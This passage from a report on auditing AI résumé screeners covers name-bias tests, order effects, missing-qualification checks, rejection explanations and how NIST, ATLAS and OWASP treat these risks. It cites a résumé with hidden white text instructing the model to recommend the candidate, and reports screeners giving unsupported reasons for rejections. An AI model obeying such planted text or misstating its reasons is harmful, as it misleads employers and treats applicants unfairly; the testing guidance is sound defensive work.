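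The evidence on biased ranking depends on the model. Gao and colleagues found small gaps in both directions between Black and White names. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference for surnames linked to protected castes and tribes in India, or in a parallel study of American surnames. Some individual scores still differed widely. One model gave the same IT résumé 55 with the name Pooja Nadar and 78 with the name Pooja Duraisamy. This shows that a name can change one applicant's score by a lot, but it isn't evidence of a consistent bias, because Roy and colleagues picked out such cases afterwards and others went in the opposite direction.

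A company can repeat the name test on its own screener, but it needs enough pairs of résumés. The margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(share of pairs where the two decisions differ ÷ number of pairs)

If the decisions differ in 5% of pairs, 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a 2-point gap. With 2,000 pairs, the margin is about 1 point.

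The test should also vary the order of the résumés if the model compares them with each other. All four of Roy and colleagues' models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. If a company entered applications alphabetically by surname, this flaw could disadvantage people with certain surnames.

A misaligned objective is the hardest of the five to test. Alignment researchers mostly study general-purpose models, and little of their work helps a company judge whether recruiters' ratings are a good target. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study that linked managers' decisions to overrule a hiring test with employees who left sooner, which is a reason to doubt recruiters' ratings.

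Practitioners can test for part of the problem themselves. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software job. One model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the applicant every time. When they asked the models to check for each qualification separately, the best model identified 87% of the missing requirements and the worst identified 26%. A company can run the same test and set a minimum score for its own model. It has to reset that minimum whenever it changes models, because the minimum that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

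This shows whether the screener applies the company's requirements, but not whether those requirements are right. To test the requirements, the company could interview a random sample of the people the screener rejected, hire the good ones and compare their later work with that of other hires. This takes months and costs money, but without it the company learns only about the people its screener passed.

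To test the screener's explanation for a rejection, the company can check each stated reason against the résumé, as Roy and colleagues did when they found unsupported justifications. It can then change the fact that the reason mentions, such as by adding database experience if the stated reason was a lack of it, and run the résumé again. If the screener still rejects the résumé but for a new reason, the first reason was at best incomplete. Neither check reveals what happened inside the model, so the recruiter has to decide whether the explanation is reliable enough to give to the applicant.

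### Where the frameworks are silent

Many companies start from an official or industry framework instead of the research. Three common ones serve quite different purposes. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to managing all kinds of AI risk. ATLAS, from the American nonprofit MITRE, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models.

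| Risk | NIST's framework | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP's 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Privacy is a goal | Lists techniques for membership inference and data extraction | Second, as disclosure of sensitive information |
| Manipulated application | Part of a general goal of security | Lists prompt injection | First, as prompt injection |
| Biased ranking | Fairness is a goal | Silent | Only as a result of an attack |
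| Misaligned objective | Indirect, through the system's purpose and validity | Silent | Largely silent |
| Unexplained rejection | Explainability and accountability are goals | Silent | Largely silent |

ATLAS and OWASP's list cover the two risks that involve an attacker but offer little on the other three. This is reasonable for security documents, but a company that used only these two would repeat the security reviews' emphasis on attacks. OWASP's list also has an item on systems with too much power to act, which would apply if the screener could send out rejections by itself.

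Even for manipulated applications, the order of the list may not suit a résumé screener. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), prompt injection comes first because it may let an attacker run commands in connected systems. A screener that only returns a rating doesn't give an attacker that access, so the worst result is a bad shortlist. It becomes much more dangerous if the company connects it to its email or personnel records. OWASP's examples include a résumé with hidden white text that tells the model to recommend the candidate. Hidden lists of skills, which are much more common in Zhang and colleagues' data, fit the prompt injection item less clearly.

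NIST's framework comes closest to covering all five. It also calls for organisations to document who is responsible for each part of managing risk, which supports the idea of a named person for each decision. Its weakness is that it sets goals but leaves the company to choose the tests and limits, such as how many pairs of names to try and how large a gap between groups is too large. It has no item called alignment, but a company that follows it has to state what the system is for, and someone could notice then that pleasing recruiters and finding good employees are different aims.

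The framework may also change. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. A company whose policy refers to "the NIST framework" should record which version it means, and should keep its own requirement to test for bias in case a later version covers bias less.
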